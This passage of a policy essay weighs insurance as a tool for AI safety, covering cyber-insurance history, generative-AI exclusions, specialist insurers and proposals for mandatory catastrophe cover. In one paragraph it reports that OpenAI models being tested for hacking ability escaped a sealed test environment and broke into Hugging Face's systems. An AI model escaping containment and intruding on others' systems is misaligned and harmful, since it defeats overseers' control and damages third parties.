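Cyber insurance covers risks closer to those of AI, and its record is worse. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on that record to argue that insurance will do little for AI safety. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) summarizes that paper's findings. Cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of on security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

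Insurers still made money. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims, less than in earlier years. An insurer can profit by estimating the average customer's losses correctly and excluding the worst disasters from coverage, without knowing which customers are careful. The premium then works much like the flat one in the example.

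Some insurers also found a cheaper way to cut claims than preventing harm. After a breach, they hired lawyers who kept damaging findings confidential, which reduced the customer's liability but made it harder for anyone to learn from the failure. Trout considers this the most serious way that regulation by insurance can fail. Similarly, insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on coaching them to avoid lawsuits rather than on making workplaces fairer. An insurer for a company like Workday could do the same.

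But cyber insurers have made multifactor authentication, one of the controls that the Pentagon struggled for years to get its suppliers to adopt, a condition of cover. An insurer can demand a precaution it knows is valuable even if it can't work out exactly how much to charge a company that lacks it.

### Why some insurers reduced harm

These cases differ most clearly in whether the insurer could see the precaution. A tank's material, its age and its leak detector are easy to record on a form, and they predict leaks fairly well. Inspectors could examine a boiler directly. A company's cybersecurity is harder to judge because it depends on what its staff do every day and on attackers who change their methods. AI is similarly hard to judge.

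Insurers also try harder to make customers safer when a single loss could hurt them badly. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention, while small customers usually get standard terms. Competition can weaken the effort, because if one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the work. American Nuclear Insurers has no competitor for some of the cover that reactors must carry.

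Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have some of the best records. Their customers share the cost of each accident, so they have a reason to press one another to be careful and to fund research that helps them all.

Large policies and a single insurer are not always necessary. Michigan's gas stations were small customers that bought modest policies from private companies. Insurers did not need to study each station closely, because they could learn most of what they needed from a few facts about its tanks. For small AI developers, the equivalent would be a short list of cheap, verifiable precautions with a known effect on losses, but nobody has such a list yet.

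### Exclusions in ordinary policies

For years, ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they often covered AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that most insurers' exposure to AI agents takes this form and that insurers have not priced it. A company with silent cover has less reason to prevent AI losses, and an insurer that hasn't thought about AI does not ask about the risk. The cover may also be unreliable. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims under cyber and professional policies.

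Insurers have started to remove cover for harm from generative AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from products and completed work. The exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including computer code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

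More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, according to Allen, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed a particularly broad exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its coverage just because a lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. AI exclusions also appear in professional liability policies and in policies that protect company directors.

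A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but some insurers may never do so. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. A lawyer told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

Allen treats these exclusions mainly as a threat to the adoption of AI, since many companies will not use a product they cannot insure. Their effect on safety is mixed. A wealthy vendor that loses silent cover has to pay for its own accidents again, so it has more reason to prevent them. A vendor with few assets becomes judgment-proof again, and its victims can no longer collect from an insurer. Exclusions may also push business customers to ask vendors harder questions, because their own insurers no longer cover AI losses.

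### What specialist insurers offer

A few insurers sell policies written for AI, and some of them examine the product. Munich Re's aiSure policies pay out if a model misses an agreed target for accuracy or error rate. AIUC requires certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Underwriters at Beazley ask how a company governs its AI before they offer cover.

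This could matter to an ordinary business-to-business vendor. In the earlier chatbot example, a vendor with only $3 million promised to cover a bank's full $10 million loss, but testing saved the vendor less than it cost. If the vendor instead bought $10 million of cover priced by risk, halving the chance of a loss through testing would cut its premium from $1 million to $500,000 a year. The testing costs $200,000, so the vendor would do it, and the bank could rely on the promise.

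Cover for catastrophes is much harder to find. Armilla, another specialist, offers at most $25 million per customer and AIUC at most $50 million. In the catastrophe example, adopting the $2 million practice would lower the developer's premium on a $50 million policy by only $100,000 a year. Even OpenAI has reportedly obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. In the 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity.

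AI is hard to insure partly because many losses could arrive together. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down on the same day. But if thousands of its customers use the same AI model, they could all file claims over a single fault. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI, and past losses range from a few hundred dollars for an airline chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

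Trout argues that insurance has the most to add for accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already press a company to prevent harm to themselves. One such accident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI that might have settled who would pay. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, and according to Allen, OpenAI had not agreed.

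Low-profile developers may buy little of this insurance. Nothing requires a company such as Arcee to insure against harm done with a model that strangers have downloaded, and few victims could trace the harm to the company. Under Public Law 85-804, the US government can agree to cover a defense contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. A contractor with that protection has little need for private insurance, so an insurer's inspectors have little influence over it.

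### A compulsory policy for catastrophes

Trout does not expect developers to buy catastrophe cover voluntarily or insurers to offer enough of it, and so proposes a narrow legal mandate. A few frontier developers would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named disasters, such as attacks with biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating and could not exclude the dangers the law named.

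Developers also could not use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the developer that covers only the developer itself. A captive moves money from one part of a company to another, so it brings in no independent inspector. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

Such a policy would be expensive. Trout's contacts in the industry suggested premiums of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and insurers would probably not offer policies above about $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. But even a high premium makes a developer careful only if adopting a safety practice lowers it.

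Trout would encourage frontier developers to form a mutual insurer to supply the missing coverage. If they refused, the government could make insurers pool their money and offer it, probably at a higher price. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) also favors a mutual, which would enforce standards, have developers review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Dattani works for AIUC too, so this is not independent support.

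A mutual with five members would have trouble spreading the risk. If each member paid $120 million a year, one $2 billion loss would use up more than three years of premiums. The mutual would need other insurers or the government to take part of the risk, at least at first.

The members might also prefer low standards, because courts often judge negligence by what the rest of an industry does. A mutual that insured the whole industry could therefore reduce claims by holding every member to the usual standard and discouraging any member from raising it. Trout acknowledges this danger and recommends strict liability, under which meeting a low industry standard would not be a defense.

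The proposal covers very few companies, which is its largest gap when it comes to developers that public pressure does not move. A $120 million premium is more than twice what Arcee had raised before it trained Trinity. Trout suggests that if a mandate covered smaller developers, the amount of insurance required could depend on the scale of their activities.

Trout is skeptical of a broad mandate that requires many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The premium example supports part of this argument, since $100 million of cover was far too little to make the developer adopt the norm.

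Yet Michigan's rule was broad and required only $1 million of cover. Trout counts tank leaks among the catastrophic risks for which insurance works well, but the average cleanup cost about $125,000, far below Trout's $100 million threshold for a catastrophe. The cover was large enough for almost any ordinary leak, and insurers knew which tanks were dangerous. A broad mandate could therefore help with harms such as leaked records or bad medical advice, once insurers know what to check, but it would do little about disasters.

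### Objections to relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout accepts that this will be difficult but replies that insurers could still base premiums on a company's size and industry. That would discourage risky activity overall, because a developer that released more products would pay more. But it would not reward a developer for testing them, so Schwarcz and Wolff are more persuasive on this point. Trout's stronger reply is that insurers can require specific safeguards, as they did with multifactor authentication.

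Insurers are especially bad at pricing dangers that they have not thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American business policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Insurers could do the same with silent AI cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses. Governments had not foreseen the attacks either, as Trout points out, so this failure is a weak reason to prefer regulators and a better reason to make insurers search for new dangers before they set a price.

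Insurers might also lobby to limit their customers' liability, which would reduce both *D* and *I*. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of the insurance industry's influence. This is only partly reassuring, because those insurers served thousands of companies with different interests, while a mutual owned by a few of the world's richest technology companies could lobby for what its owners wanted.

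Finally, a government that leaves safety to insurers may never develop the expertise to regulate AI itself. Trout responds that private and public rules can support each other, citing car insurers that lobbied for compulsory airbags. The successful cases also combined insurance with public rules. The Environmental Protection Agency set standards for fuel tanks, states adopted boiler codes, and a federal commission licensed reactors, so these cases don't show what insurers would achieve without a regulator.

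### Allen's four measures

Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, wants the government to make AI easier to insure without requiring anyone to buy insurance. The first step would be a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report minor failures anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but the law would require them to report severe failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, despite their doubts about insurance, also want compulsory reporting of standardized incident data. The database may be the most useful of the four measures for obscure developers, because insurers need such data to learn which cheap precautions work.

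The second measure is a working group of federal and state officials to review the exclusions before they become standard. The group would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, imposed a similar rule for cyber losses starting in 2020. Clear answers would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but they would reach every business that buys a policy, including vendors that no safety index has graded.

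Allen's third proposal is a government backstop for catastrophes, modeled on nuclear insurance. Each developer would have private cover, the industry would share the next layer of losses, and the government would pay only for losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues sketch a version with about $500 million in the first layer and tens of billions in the second. The shared layer could improve safety, because each developer would lose money if a rival had an accident. The government's layer could weaken it if developers got that protection from the largest losses for free.

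The fourth measure would license independent organizations to verify AI systems. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five of them in a voluntary trial from July 2027. If someone sues a verified company, the verification will count as evidence in the company's favor. An Ohio bill would go further by having courts presume that a verified company is not liable for harms in the category the verifier checked.

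Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, also sponsored Allen's paper. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that verifiers would need a license, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. However, licensing did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

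Allen also notes that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money at stake. That is a better safeguard than the license, as long as the developer remains liable. If verification makes lawsuits much harder to win, as the Ohio bill intends, the insurer expects to pay less whether or not the verifier did a good job, so it has less reason to check the verifier's work.
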